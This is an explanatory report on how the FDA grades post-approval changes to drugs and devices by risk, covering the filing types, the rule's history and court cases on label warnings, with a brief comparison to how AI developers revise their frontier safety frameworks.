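# Tiered change notification for approved drugs and medical devices, and its use as a model for AI safety policies

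## Why are changes to approved drugs and devices graded?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine or medical device may be sold in the United States. Its decision is based on a particular product made in a particular way, but companies often change both. They buy new machines, switch suppliers, move production to another plant, rewrite labels and update software. Some of these changes could make the product less effective or more dangerous, while many would make no difference to patients. The FDA therefore sorts changes by risk, a system this report calls tiered change notification. A drug company needs the agency's agreement before it sells a drug made with a major change. It must notify the agency of a moderate change, and it can report a minor one afterwards in a yearly filing. Device makers follow different rules with the same purpose.

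### What approval covers

A company applying for approval of a new drug must fully describe the methods, facilities and controls it uses to make, process and pack the drug, according to the preamble to the FDA's 2004 rule on manufacturing changes. It must also supply specifications, meaning the tests and laboratory procedures used on a material and the limits the material has to meet. Specifications cover raw materials, reagents and packaging as well as the active ingredient. Several commenters asked the FDA to drop such lesser materials from the definition, but the agency refused because these materials are part of the manufacturing method and can directly affect the quality of the drug.

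The FDA reviews a drug with a certain composition, made by a certain process, so a later change to either can mean that the review no longer applies. If the company switches to a different binder in a tablet, for example, the tablet may dissolve more slowly and less of the drug may reach the blood, even though the active ingredient and the dose on the label stay the same. The FDA's finding that the drug is safe and effective was based on the old tablet and may not hold for the new one.

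The law accordingly measures each change against an approved baseline, which is the version of a product or document that the reviewer, here the FDA, last examined and accepted. The U.S. Code section *Manufacturing changes* covers "a change from the manufacturing process approved". The current regulation, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the eCFR, requires a company to notify the FDA of each change in each "condition established" in the approved application, beyond the variations that the application already allows.

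A fixed baseline also stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. The FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms; Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), a guidance for ordinary tablets and capsules, lets a company change the amounts of inactive ingredients and report this only in its yearly filing, as long as the changes total no more than 5 percent of the tablet's weight. Suppose a tablet contains lactose and cellulose as fillers. The company raises the lactose by 2 percent of the tablet's weight and cuts the cellulose by the same amount, which counts as a 4 percent change. A year later it does the same again. Compared with the tablet then on sale, the second change is also only 4 percent. But under the guidance, companies should measure from the approved composition, not from one already altered by minor changes. The total is therefore 8 percent, which needs the FDA's approval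 first.

How a product gets its baseline depends on the type of application. A new drug application (NDA) presents the full evidence for a new medicine, including clinical trials. When Congress introduced the NDA in 1938, the FDA had to consider only safety. The requirement to show that a drug works came later, according to the *Food and Drug Administration Modernization and Accountability Act of 1997* (Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, 1997). The maker of a generic files an abbreviated new drug application, which relies on the FDA's earlier findings about an existing drug and shows that the generic is equivalent to it.

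Vaccines, blood products and similar medicines need a biologics licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, the applicant must show that the product is safe, pure and potent, and that the manufacturing plant can keep it so. The baseline for these medicines therefore directly includes the plant as well as the product.

Devices reach the market by two main routes. For most moderate-risk devices, the company submits a 510(k), a notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA then "clears" it. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must present evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Because 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison, a later change to the device could make that comparison invalid.

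### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose a company that makes an ordinary tablet wants to replace a worn tablet press with a new one of the same design and to add an inactive ingredient that the tablet has never contained. Under the 1995 guidance, the FDA treats replacing the press as a change unlikely to matter. The company updates its production records, puts one batch into long-term storage to see how it keeps, and describes the replacement in its annual report.

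A new inactive ingredient generally falls into the highest of the guidance's three levels. The company must collect data on how well the new tablet keeps and how it dissolves. It must usually also run a bioequivalence study, in which fasting volunteers take the old and new tablets on separate occasions and give a series of blood samples, to compare how fast and how completely the drug enters the blood. The company may not sell the new version until the FDA has approved it. The current regulation makes the same broad division. A company can generally report a change to equipment of the same design and operating principles in its annual report, but it normally needs prior approval for a change in inactive ingredients.

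A regulator who treated the two changes alike would handle one of them wrongly. Requiring prior review of every change would delay installing the press, possibly for months. In 1997 the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources printed targets for speeding up the FDA's reviews. The agency was to act on 90 percent of manufacturing supplements, the filings in which companies describe such changes, within six months. By 2002 it was to act on 90 percent of those needing prior approval within four months. Even if the FDA met that target, a company could wait four months to install a machine and would keep using the old one in the meantime. If the change would have made production more reliable, the delay would hurt patients too.

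This error also affects the FDA, since reviewing a change to a tablet press takes time away from riskier changes. In *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), a notice asking for comments on its older guidances, the FDA credits grading with fewer delays in distribution, significant savings for industry and a sharper focus on the changes that threaten quality most. The agency gives no figure for the savings and is describing its own programme, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt when fewer changes wait for a decision.

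The opposite error is to let a harmful change through unreviewed. The FDA gave an example in the Federal Register involving slow-release tablets. If a company shows that a laboratory dissolution test predicts how the drug behaves in the body, it can use that test instead of studies in people when it makes later changes. But the company may believe it has shown this when the FDA, looking at the same data, would disagree. If the company went ahead on its own judgement, it could distribute a drug that no longer behaved in the body like the approved one.

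Requiring review for more changes catches more harmful ones but also delays more harmless ones, so no line between reviewed and unreviewed changes avoids both errors. The delays are harder to see, because a bad batch can lead to injured patients and a recall, whereas an improvement that arrives eight months late goes almost unnoticed. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources thought the law had come to neglect the losses from delay. Since 1938 Congress had repeatedly strengthened the FDA's power to keep bad products off the market, and by the committee's count it had acted only once, in 1992, to strengthen the agency's ability to approve good ones. The committee adopted an advisory panel's view that approving useful products "can be as important as preventing the marketing of harmful or ineffective products". The panel was writing about new products, but its reasoning also applies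 to improved versions of existing ones, where the stakes are usually smaller.

### Grading by what could happen

Regulators also have to decide what to base the grade on. Several commenters on the FDA's proposed rule wanted the filing requirement to depend on test results. If the product tested the same before and after a change, the company could file less. This has some merit, since the company has the data and reviewing a change that demonstrably had no effect seems a poor use of a reviewer's time.

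The FDA replied in the Federal Register that Congress had tied the category to a change's potential for harm, whatever the company's studies found. The agency's practical reason was that somebody has to check whether those studies were good enough and whether the data support the conclusion. If a company's own finding of "no effect" were enough to avoid review, weak studies could go unchecked along with good ones. The drawback is that some changes wait for approval even though the company's evidence is sound.

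The potential for harm depends on the product as well as the change. New packaging is generally a bigger concern for an injected drug than for a tablet, because chemicals from the container are more likely to seep into the injected drug and more likely to cause a reaction if they do. The FDA did allow a version of the commenters' idea: a company could submit its own decision tree in advance, as part of a testing plan, and the agency would judge whether the tree properly accounted for potential harm.

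Under the U.S. Code, a company must validate the effects of every manufacturing change, major or minor, before it distributes the drug. The FDA's rule uses the word "assess" because "validate" already had a narrower technical meaning in the industry. The category of the change determines when the FDA sees the evidence and whether the company has to wait for an answer. For a minor change, the company can distribute the drug before the FDA has looked at the evidence.

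### From guidance to law

The present system grew out of a complaint that too many changes needed permission. Under the regulations that the 2004 rule replaced, every change of manufacturing site for a finished drug required prior approval. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, a national committee on cancer and AIDS drugs recommended in 1990 that the FDA automatically approve minor technical changes, including manufacturing modifications.

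To relax the rules safely, the FDA needed to know which changes mattered. It sponsored research at the University of Maryland and elsewhere on how manufacturing changes affect ordinary tablets and capsules, and it drew on workshops with industry scientists. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed letting companies change how they made approved products without prior approval where the risks were negligible, so that they could modernise their plants, as The Pharma Letter reported in *Clinton Announces FDA Reform Proposals*. The FDA issued the tablet guidance that November and presented it as fulfilling a White House commitment to reduce the number of changes that needed prior approval. It was the first of the scale-up and postapproval changes (SUPAC) guidances, where "scale-up" means moving from small batches to large ones.

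Congress wrote the approach into law with the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, which the president signed on 21 November 1997. Section 116 of the act added section 506A to the main drug statute. The U.S. Code defines a major change as one with "substantial potential to adversely affect" the identity, strength, quality, purity or potency of a drug, as these may relate to its safety or effectiveness. Changes to the formula or specifications count as major unless the FDA exempts them. For all other changes, the FDA can either require a filing before distribution or accept a report. This was more cautious than the automatic approval that the 1990 committee had wanted, because the FDA could still reject a filing and stop the company from distributing the changed drug.

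Congress expected manufacturing science to advance, so it also let the FDA move a type of change from one class to another by regulation or guidance. The agency put broad categories into its regulation and left most of the detail to guidance, which it can revise more quickly.

The FDA proposed the regulation in June 1999 and published the final version on 8 April 2004, with effect from 22 June. The statute, section 506A, had already come into force in November 1999, two years after enactment, so companies worked from an interim guidance until the final rule replaced it. More than 30 companies, trade associations and others commented on the proposal. Many objected that Congress had wanted only a small number of changes to need prior approval, and several complained that the FDA was adding new categories and more paperwork.

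In reply, the FDA estimated in the Federal Register that about 1,283 manufacturing changes then reported in supplements would move to annual reports. Only a few types of site change would still need prior approval. Moving production between two buildings at one site, which the earlier guidances had placed in the annual report, would generally need no notice. The estimate covered only the reduction in paperwork. Experience would have to show whether the FDA had put each change in the right category.

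Parts of the system are old. The FDA finished the scale-up guidances between 1995 and 1997 and has since updated only the one on equipment, in 2014. In March 2026 the FDA asked companies which parts they still used and which conflicted with newer guidance. It said the core principle of grading changes by risk was still relevant.

### A similar question for AI developers

A related problem arises with frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR found that the frameworks commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would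 pose severe risk and the developer would need new protections. Developers may revise their frameworks as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. A revision might correct a typing error or raise a threshold that outsiders were relying on. In either case, somebody has to decide whom to tell, whether to tell them before or after the change takes effect, and whether anyone else must agree to it.

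## How does the FDA sort changes to an approved drug?

Under section 314.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 314.70), a company that wants to change an approved drug assesses how much harm the change could do. That assessment determines which of four filings the company makes and when it may start selling the changed drug. Makers of generics use the same four filings, and biologics have a parallel regulation. Companies don't have to tell the FDA about purely editorial changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in an application or reformatting a production record.

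### The test and its three grades

The company applies the statute's test of whether the change could harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as these may relate to safety or effectiveness. Identity means the drug is what its label names. The main guidance on the regulation, the FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), gives examples of the other four. Strength includes the amount of active ingredient and whether every tablet contains the same amount. Quality includes physical, chemical and biological properties, and purity concerns impurities and breakdown products. Potency includes how much of the drug reaches the blood. A slightly paler tablet has changed physically, but the change doesn't affect safety or effectiveness because the patient still gets the same treatment.

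The FDA grades a change by its potential for harm: major if the potential is substantial, moderate if it is moderate, and minor if it is minimal. Several commenters on the proposed rule asked for unambiguous definitions of these words. The FDA declined, replying in the Federal Register that the regulation covers many types of change to a broad range of products and that examples would be the easiest way to illustrate the grades. A company looks for its change among the examples in the regulation and the guidance, and can ask the FDA's reviewers if it appears in neither. The grade of an unusual change is therefore less predictable and more open to argument than that of a common one.

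Two defaults apply to many changes that the examples don't cover. Changes to the formula or specifications are major by statute unless the FDA exempts them, and a change to the process for making a finished drug is moderate unless the guidance classifies it differently. The guidance classifies a fundamental change of technology as major, such as switching from drying material on oven trays to drying it in a stream of air.

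### What the company must check first

The law requires the company to assess a change of any grade before distributing the changed drug. The company checks that the drug, and any ingredient or half-finished material involved, still meets the approved specifications. Those tests may miss a new problem, so the guidance recommends additional tests suited to the change. For example, the company might measure how hard an altered tablet is and how easily it crumbles, or how much moisture gets into an altered bottle. The company then usually compares the drug made before the change with that made after it. The results need not be identical. Often the company sets an acceptable margin in advance and checks statistically that the difference falls within it.

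These results can move a change into a stricter category but not a milder one. Suppose a company changes its process in a way that would normally need only 30 days' notice, then finds that the drug forms a new breakdown product. According to the Federal Register, the company must get the FDA's approval before selling the drug, even if it believes the substance is harmless.

Some tests are too weak for a passing result to mean much. The standard sterility test reliably fails a batch only when at least 14 percent of its units are contaminated. The FDA normally expects fewer than 0.1 percent of units to be non-sterile when a company fills containers under sterile conditions, and fewer than 0.0001 percent when it sterilises the drug in its final container. A batch with 5 percent of its units contaminated could pass the test, even though that is at least 50 times the rate the FDA expects.

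The company may also lack information that the FDA has. Makers of packaging materials usually keep their manufacturing processes secret from drug companies and disclose them only to the agency. A company that switches to a different plastic may therefore not know every impurity the plastic could add to its drug.

### The four filings

A major change needs a prior approval supplement (PAS), in which the company describes the change in detail, names the products and sites involved, explains how it studied the effects and supplies the data. For sterilisation processes, natural products and certain biotechnology drugs, it also includes its plans for proving that the process works and a list of the relevant operating procedures. The company may not distribute the changed drug until the FDA sends a formal approval letter.

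A company can ask the FDA to review a PAS faster for public health reasons, such as a drug shortage, or because a delay would cause the company extraordinary hardship. A fire or the sudden loss of a supplier would qualify as hardship, but poor planning would not.

A company reports a moderate change in one of two supplements. The first is the "changes being effected in 30 days" supplement (CBE-30). It must contain everything a PAS does, plus the reason for the change and the date the company will make it. The company may start distributing the changed drug 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless the agency objects, so it usually waits much less time than it would with a PAS.

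For some moderate changes, the company may begin distributing the changed drug as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, which is then called a CBE-0 and has the same contents as a CBE-30. When a commenter asked how the FDA chooses between the two, the agency answered that it could give no general list because the considerations differ for each type of change. They include the form of the drug, how patients take it and whether the FDA needs to verify compliance. The FDA also considers whether companies' filings for that type of change are usually complete, since a 30-day check would then find little. Companies also use a CBE-0 to strengthen the warnings on a label, an exception whose history the next section covers.

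The company fully describes each minor change in its next annual report. It also includes the test data, the date the change took effect and a statement that it has assessed the effects. A few commenters called the date requirement a burden, but the FDA kept it because reviewers can use the date to identify the batches that a change may have affected and compare them with earlier ones.

The regulation requires neither a waiting period nor FDA approval for minor changes. The FDA can still check the list of changes for any that belonged in a supplement, and its inspectors can examine the company's records. The list has to be specific enough for the FDA to make that check. "A change in the drug product specification" would be too vague, but saying that the company deleted the test for how easily the tablets crumble would be clear.

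Moving work to another plant can require any of the four filings. Under the FDA's 2004 guidance, a company needs a PAS to move tablet production to a plant that the FDA has never inspected for that type of work. If the plant has passed such an inspection, moving production of an ordinary tablet there needs a CBE-30. Moving production of the final intermediate, the last substance made before the active ingredient, needs only a CBE-0. A company that moves only the packing of filled bottles into cartons can report the move in its annual report, provided that the new plant has a satisfactory inspection.

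### The 30-day window

The FDA rarely finishes reviewing a CBE-30 within 30 days. It uses those 30 days to check whether the company chose the right category and whether any required information is missing. If the change is a major one, the FDA tells the company, which must wait for approval. If information is missing, the company must supply it before distributing the changed drug. The proposed rule would have made the company wait until the FDA decided that the filing complied. A commenter pointed out that this decision had no deadline and could take months, and the agency dropped the condition.

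Another commenter saw no material advantage in the 30-day window, because reviewers would handle each filing twice, first for completeness and then for substance, while companies would wait without becoming any surer of approval. The commenter suggested that the FDA accept a CBE-0 for all these changes. The agency replied in the Federal Register that some of them had previously needed prior approval, so the new filing shortened the wait for those. It added that the window would let it stop a wrongly classified major change before the changed drug reached the public.

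The commenter had a point, since the FDA cannot establish whether a company's data are sound in a 30-day check for completeness. But checking the category takes much less time than a full review, and it can catch a company treating a major change as a moderate one, which is a serious mistake.

### If the FDA later disapproves

A company can begin selling the changed drug before the FDA approves the CBE-30 or CBE-0, but if the agency then disapproves it, the agency may order the company to stop distributing the drug made with the change. One commenter complained that this reversed a long-standing policy of letting companies correct deficiencies while the drug stayed on sale. Another wanted the FDA to use the power only where it could demonstrate harm. The agency kept the power, which Congress had written into the statute, but promised to make every effort to resolve problems without taking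 the drug off the market. It would order a company to stop distribution if continued sale might endanger public health or if it could not resolve the matter another way.

The threat of such an order may make companies too cautious. A commenter on the parallel rule for biologics wrote that many blood establishments would not attempt the faster filings because they feared a recall if they misjudged the category, and so were adopting new technology more slowly than necessary. The FDA disagreed, pointing out that the 30-day window exists so that it can catch a wrong category before distribution. This is less reassuring for a company that chooses the right category but whose data later fail to satisfy the FDA. In that case, the agency promised only to work with the company to limit the impact.

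### How guidance can lower a category

The text of the regulation does not always settle which filing a company needs, because the FDA can use guidance to place a change in a less burdensome category. Guidance is normally not binding, but the regulation requires a company to use the less burdensome filing where a guidance provides for one. The FDA's 2004 guidance therefore includes a note that it is binding insofar as it adjusts reporting categories; the rest of the document consists of recommendations.

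For example, the regulation classes changes that may affect sterility as major. But under the guidance, a company that passes its drug through one sterilising filter can add a second filter after it and file only a CBE-30.

The FDA later moved more changes into the annual report. The number of manufacturing supplements had been rising for several years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014), so the agency examined which types of change companies were submitting. In March 2014 it issued *CMC Postapproval Manufacturing Changes To Be Documented in Annual Reports* (2014), a guidance on chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) that describes changes the agency had determined were likely to have minimal potential for harm. A company can also seek a less strict reporting category for its own future changes by agreeing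 on a testing plan with the FDA in advance, as a later section explains.

### Six changes to one tablet

Suppose a company sells an ordinary tablet in a plastic bottle and plans six unrelated changes.

| Change | Filing | When the company may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new inactive ingredient | PAS | After the FDA approves the supplement |
| Tighten the specification by adding a test | CBE-0 | When the FDA receives the supplement |
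| Delete a test to match an official compendium | CBE-30 | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects |
| Replace a machine with one of the same design and operating principles | Annual report | After the company's own assessment |
| Use less colouring | Annual report | After the company's own assessment |
| Change the bottle's shape but not the number of tablets | Annual report | After the company's own assessment |

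**New inactive ingredient.** The regulation lists changes to the formula, expressly including inactive ingredients, as major. A new ingredient also usually requires a bioequivalence study, which is a second reason for a PAS because any change that requires such a study is major.

When a company tightens a drug's specification, the filing depends on how it does so. If it adds a test that gives more assurance of the drug's quality, it files a CBE-0. Several commenters thought that companies could report such an improvement in the annual report instead. The FDA replied that whether a change gives more assurance is a subjective judgement, and that a change reported annually might be in effect for a year before the agency could review it.

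An apparent improvement can also make a drug worse. In its discussion of sterile drugs, the FDA gave the example of a more stringent sterilisation process. In theory it leaves fewer non-sterile units, but it may damage the container so that the drug does not stay sterile.

The company might instead keep its existing test and narrow the limits. For example, it might accept only tablets with 98 to 102 percent of the labelled dose, where it used to accept 95 to 105 percent. Under the guidance, the company would report this change in its annual report. The milder treatment makes sense because the FDA has no new test to evaluate, and any batch that meets the new limits would also have met the old ones. Loosening the limits for a finished tablet would generally need a PAS.

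**Test deleted to match a compendium.** The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) is an official compendium, meaning a published collection of quality standards for drugs. A non-governmental organisation of the same name produces it. The company would need a PAS to drop a test from the finished tablet's specification on its own initiative, but the change is only moderate if it drops the test because the USP has done so. This is because an independent body has reviewed the deletion and the FDA has had a chance to comment on it in general.

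Of the 18 comments that the FDA received on changes made to match a compendium, such as the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), 15 asked it to accept any such change in the annual report. But a USP standard is not necessarily written with a particular company's tablet in mind, and the FDA sometimes requires extra tests as a condition of approval, for example for an impurity that the standard does not cover. If every change made to match the USP could go in the annual report, a company might think it could drop those tests.

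The agency refused in the final rule but partly gave way seven months later. In *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA; Specifications* (2004), the FDA announced that it did not intend to act against companies that kept reporting these deletions annually. It had not meant to increase the number of supplements, and it planned to clarify which deletions could go in the annual report. The regulation still called for a CBE-30 in the eCFR text of August 2026.

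**Like-for-like equipment.** When a company replaces a machine with one of the same design, as in the tablet press example earlier, it describes the change in its annual report. A machine of a different design would normally need a CBE-30. One commenter argued that companies should not have to report like-for-like replacements at all. The FDA answered that the drugs and processes it regulates are too diverse for a blanket exemption, but that it might later relax the requirement for specific cases.

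The rule is stricter for protein drugs, where even switching to a machine of the same design is not a minor change if its capacity differs. Proteins can lose their structure under mechanical stress, and they stick to some surfaces more than others.

**Using less colouring** in a tablet changes its formula, which would ordinarily make it a major change. But since 1985 the regulation has had an exception for removing or reducing an ingredient that is there only for its colour. The exception doesn't cover replacing one colour with another, which puts a different substance into the tablet rather than less of one the FDA has already reviewed. A commenter wanted the exception to include replacement colours already used in other approved drugs, but the FDA preferred to deal with replacements in guidance, where it could explain the conditions.

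**A new bottle shape** is a minor change here because the drug is a non-sterile solid, the number of tablets stays the same, and the company keeps the same type of container and closure. The same change would need a CBE-0 if the drug were a non-sterile liquid. It would need a PAS if the drug were sterile, since even a small change to the container may affect sterility.

The company would need a CBE-30 to change the number of tablets in a bottle that goes straight to the patient. Several commenters found this illogical when the bottle grows in proportion to its contents. The FDA was concerned that the wrong number of tablets could encourage patients to take a drug for too long or stop too soon. A few drugs can cause permanent liver damage if patients take them for longer than the label recommends, and a course of antibiotics may fail if it is too short.

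The six changes get separate filings because they are unrelated. For related changes, the guidance recommends the strictest category that applies to any of them. For example, if the new inactive ingredient required an extra impurity test, the company would include the test in the ingredient's PAS.

### How many supplements the FDA receives

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the FDA received 1,667 manufacturing supplements that needed prior approval and 1,787 that did not. These figures come from its *Performance Report to Congress* on the programme under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review. They cover new drug applications and biologics licences but not generics.

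Supplements needing prior approval were 33 percent above their average for the previous five years, while other supplements were up only 5 percent. Prior approval supplements made up 48 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in fiscal year 2020. The counts alone cannot show whether companies made more major changes or classified their changes more cautiously.

The FDA still has the review goals that the Senate committee printed in 1997, which are to review 90 percent of prior approval supplements within four months and 90 percent of the others within six months. Of the supplements it received in fiscal year 2024, the agency reviewed 97 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second on time. Its preliminary results for 2025 were 96 and 98 percent, with more than a third of the supplements still under review.

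The goal is probably longer for a CBE-30 or CBE-0 than for a PAS because the company does not have to wait for the decision. With a PAS, every month of review keeps the changed drug off the market. With a CBE-30 the company can start selling after 30 days, and with a CBE-0 it can start at once. If the FDA then takes the full six months, patients could be taking the changed drug for about five months under a CBE-30, or six under a CBE-0, before the agency decides whether the evidence supports it. The longer goal is reasonable only if companies and the FDA have kept the riskiest changes out of these two filings.

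The figures exclude annual reports because the FDA's goals under the fee programme do not cover them. A single annual report can also describe many minor changes. The supplement counts therefore do not show how many changes companies make in a year, or how many of them the FDA learns about only afterwards.

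## When may a company change a label before the FDA agrees?

A drug's label includes the sticker on the bottle, the long document written for doctors, and any leaflet that comes with the drug. The FDA approves its exact text, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), so the label is part of the approved baseline and a company normally needs a PAS to change it. But a company that wants to strengthen a warning can file a CBE-0 and use the new label as soon as the FDA receives the filing, though it still has to wait for approval to weaken one.

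### What a company can change alone

The regulation in the eCFR lets a company add or strengthen a warning, a precaution, a side effect or a contraindication (a situation in which the drug's risks outweigh any benefit). The company can also strengthen dosing instructions meant to make the drug safer and statements about abuse, dependence or overdose. It can delete a claim about what the drug treats or how well it works if the claim is false, misleading or unsupported. The FDA can ask a company to use a CBE-0 for a label change that would normally need prior approval.

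For all of these changes, the new label must reflect newly acquired information. The FDA added this condition to the regulation in 2008 and explained that a new analysis of old reports counts if it shows that a risk is more severe or more frequent than the company had previously told the agency. For a new warning or side effect, the evidence that the drug causes the harm must also meet the FDA's usual labeling standard. Reasonable evidence is enough for a warning, so the company does not have to wait for proof.

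The company can't use this route to change the Highlights, a summary at the start of the label. But the FDA wrote in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018), a notice mainly about generics, that it typically either waives this restriction at a company's request or asks the company for a CBE-0 itself. Nearly all changes to a Medication Guide, a handout for patients that the FDA requires for some drugs, also need prior approval.

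The FDA still reviews the new text and can reject it. In the meantime, the company must promptly update its advertising to match the new label.

### Why weakening a warning has to wait

Deleting a sound safety warning is usually a worse mistake than adding one on thin evidence, and its harm is harder to reverse. If a company warns that its drug may damage the liver and the FDA later finds the evidence too thin, some patients may have gone without a useful drug for a few months. If the company instead deletes a sound warning about liver damage, some patients may suffer permanent injury before the FDA restores it.

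The company's commercial interests support the same conclusion. A weaker warning tends to help sales, so the company has a reason to interpret the evidence in favor of one. A stronger warning tends to reduce sales, so the company is less likely to be adding it for its own benefit, although it may be worried about lawsuits. This argument also applies to claims about what a drug can do. Deleting an unsupported claim shrinks the drug's market, while adding a new use expands it and needs prior approval.

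### Responsibility for a missing warning

Since a company can strengthen a warning on its own, a court can hold it responsible for failing to do so. Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, directly into her vein, a method called "IV push". The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

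Phenergan's label warned about gangrene from injection into an artery, but it had no specific warning about IV push. Giving the drug through a saline drip instead almost entirely removes the risk, because the saline does not flow properly unless the needle is in a vein. Levine sued under state law for inadequate warning. The jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

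Wyeth argued that federal law barred the claim. Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both. The FDA had approved Phenergan's label and told Wyeth in 1998 that the printed version had to be identical to the approved text. Wyeth said it could not have added the warning without breaking federal law. It also objected to letting a lay jury override an expert agency's judgement.

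The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Wyeth because the company could have strengthened the warning through a CBE-0. Wyeth learned of the first amputation in 1967, and Levine presented evidence of at least 20 before her own. The company could have analysed these cases as they accumulated and changed the label. Neither Wyeth nor the government could name a case where the FDA had taken enforcement action against a company for strengthening a warning this way.

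The majority held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Before 2007, the FDA had no power to order a company to revise its label. When Congress gave the FDA that power, it left out a Senate provision that would have required the agency to approve all label changes in advance.

Wyeth could still have won by presenting "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The company had proposed different wording in 1988, and the FDA eventually told it to keep the existing text. But the Vermont courts found that the proposed wording was no stronger and that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to IV push. The dissenting justices thought the FDA had considered IV push more closely.

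The history of the label supports the majority's view that someone other than the FDA has to keep warnings up to date. Wyeth filed a label supplement in 1981, and the agency approved it in 1998. That delay may be exceptional, but doctors could have gone years without a needed warning if the company had been required to wait for permission.

### Generic makers cannot act alone

In 2001 and 2002, doctors prescribed Reglan, a brand of the digestive drug metoclopramide, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy. Pharmacists gave both women the generic version, and after several years on it, both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29 percent of patients who take metoclopramide for several years. The label had mentioned it since 1985, but the women argued that the label greatly understated the risk.

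They sued the generic makers, which, unlike Wyeth, were required by a 1984 law to use the brand's safety label. The FDA told the court that this duty continues after approval. A generic maker can use a CBE-0 only to match a change in the brand's label or to follow the FDA's instructions. It can't send doctors a letter with a substantial new warning either, because the FDA counts such letters as labelling. According to the agency, a generic maker that saw a need for a stronger warning had to ask the FDA, which would then work with the brand's maker to change both labels.

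Generic drug makers won *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011) in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four. The majority asked what a company could do independently under federal law. These companies could ask the FDA for help, but they could adopt a safer label only if the FDA agreed and the brand's label changed too.

The plaintiffs replied that the companies had never asked the FDA for a better label, so they could not show that one was impossible. The majority called this a fair argument but rejected it. It reasoned that if courts could assume the government might have cooperated, they could dismiss most conflicts between state and federal law. For example, a court could assume that the companies might have persuaded Congress to rewrite the statute.

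If the pharmacists had dispensed Reglan, the women could have pursued their claims against its maker under the Wyeth ruling. The majority conceded that this difference between brand-name and generic drugs "makes little sense" from the women's perspective, but left it to Congress and the FDA to change the rules.

In November 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen warnings through a CBE-0, even if their labels temporarily differed from the brand's. The agency acknowledged in the proposal that patients could generally sue a brand's maker, but not a generic maker, over a missing warning, according to RAPS's *FDA to Release Major Generic Drug Labeling Rule*.

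Supporters said that doctors and patients would learn about new risks sooner. Several argued that the possibility of lawsuits would encourage generic makers to keep their labels current. Opponents answered that generic makers often lack the full safety data needed to judge a drug's risks. Several generic versions of one drug might carry different warnings until the FDA chose between them, which could confuse doctors and make patients doubt that generics are equivalent to the brand-name drug.

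Opponents also predicted higher prices and shortages if companies left the market, but most of their economic concerns were about lawsuits. The FDA's leaders dropped the plan in December 2018, citing manufacturers' fears of new burdens and liabilities, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels*. The FDA concluded that the proposal had significant potential downsides and that finishing it would be a poor use of resources.

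The objection about data has some merit, because a company that sees only part of the evidence is more likely to misjudge it. But generic makers already have to collect and evaluate reports of side effects, and they must act when their labels become inaccurate. They can propose a stronger warning in a PAS, then wait for the FDA to approve it. The gap is widest when the brand's maker has stopped selling the drug and given up its approval, because then no company can strengthen the warning on its own.

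### When the FDA has already refused

The Wyeth ruling left open what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning. That question arose again over Fosamax, Merck's drug for osteoporosis. Fosamax helps prevent fractures by slowing the breakdown of old bone. But this may also stop tiny cracks in the thigh bone from healing, so that they grow into a complete break called an atypical femoral fracture. One woman who had taken Fosamax for about ten years was unlocking her front door when her leg gave way.

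Merck had told the FDA about a theoretical risk before the drug's approval in 1995, and evidence accumulated afterwards. In 2008 the company asked for prior approval of two additions to the label. The FDA agreed to list thigh fractures as a side effect but rejected a longer precaution about "stress fractures", saying that these might not be clearly related to the atypical fractures in the medical literature. It invited Merck to correct the application. Merck instead withdrew it, added the side effect through a CBE-0, and left the precautions unchanged. The FDA ordered a warning about atypical fractures in 2011.

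More than 500 patients sued. Merck conceded that it could have tried to add a warning on its own before 2010, but argued that the 2008 refusal showed the FDA would have rejected it. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court set two conditions for this defence. The company must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and the FDA must have told the company that it would not approve that warning. A judge decides whether both conditions are met, because judges are better placed than juries to interpret an agency's decisions.

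All nine justices agreed to send the case back to the lower courts, where the meaning of the refusal was still in dispute. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for the patients. According to *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court could not tell whether the FDA had found too little evidence of a link or had objected to Merck's description of the injury. The court held that in such a close case it had to choose the reading that let the lawsuits continue. The firm argued that the court had misread the 2019 ruling. The industry group PhRMA (2025) told the Supreme Court that the decision broke with six years of case law.

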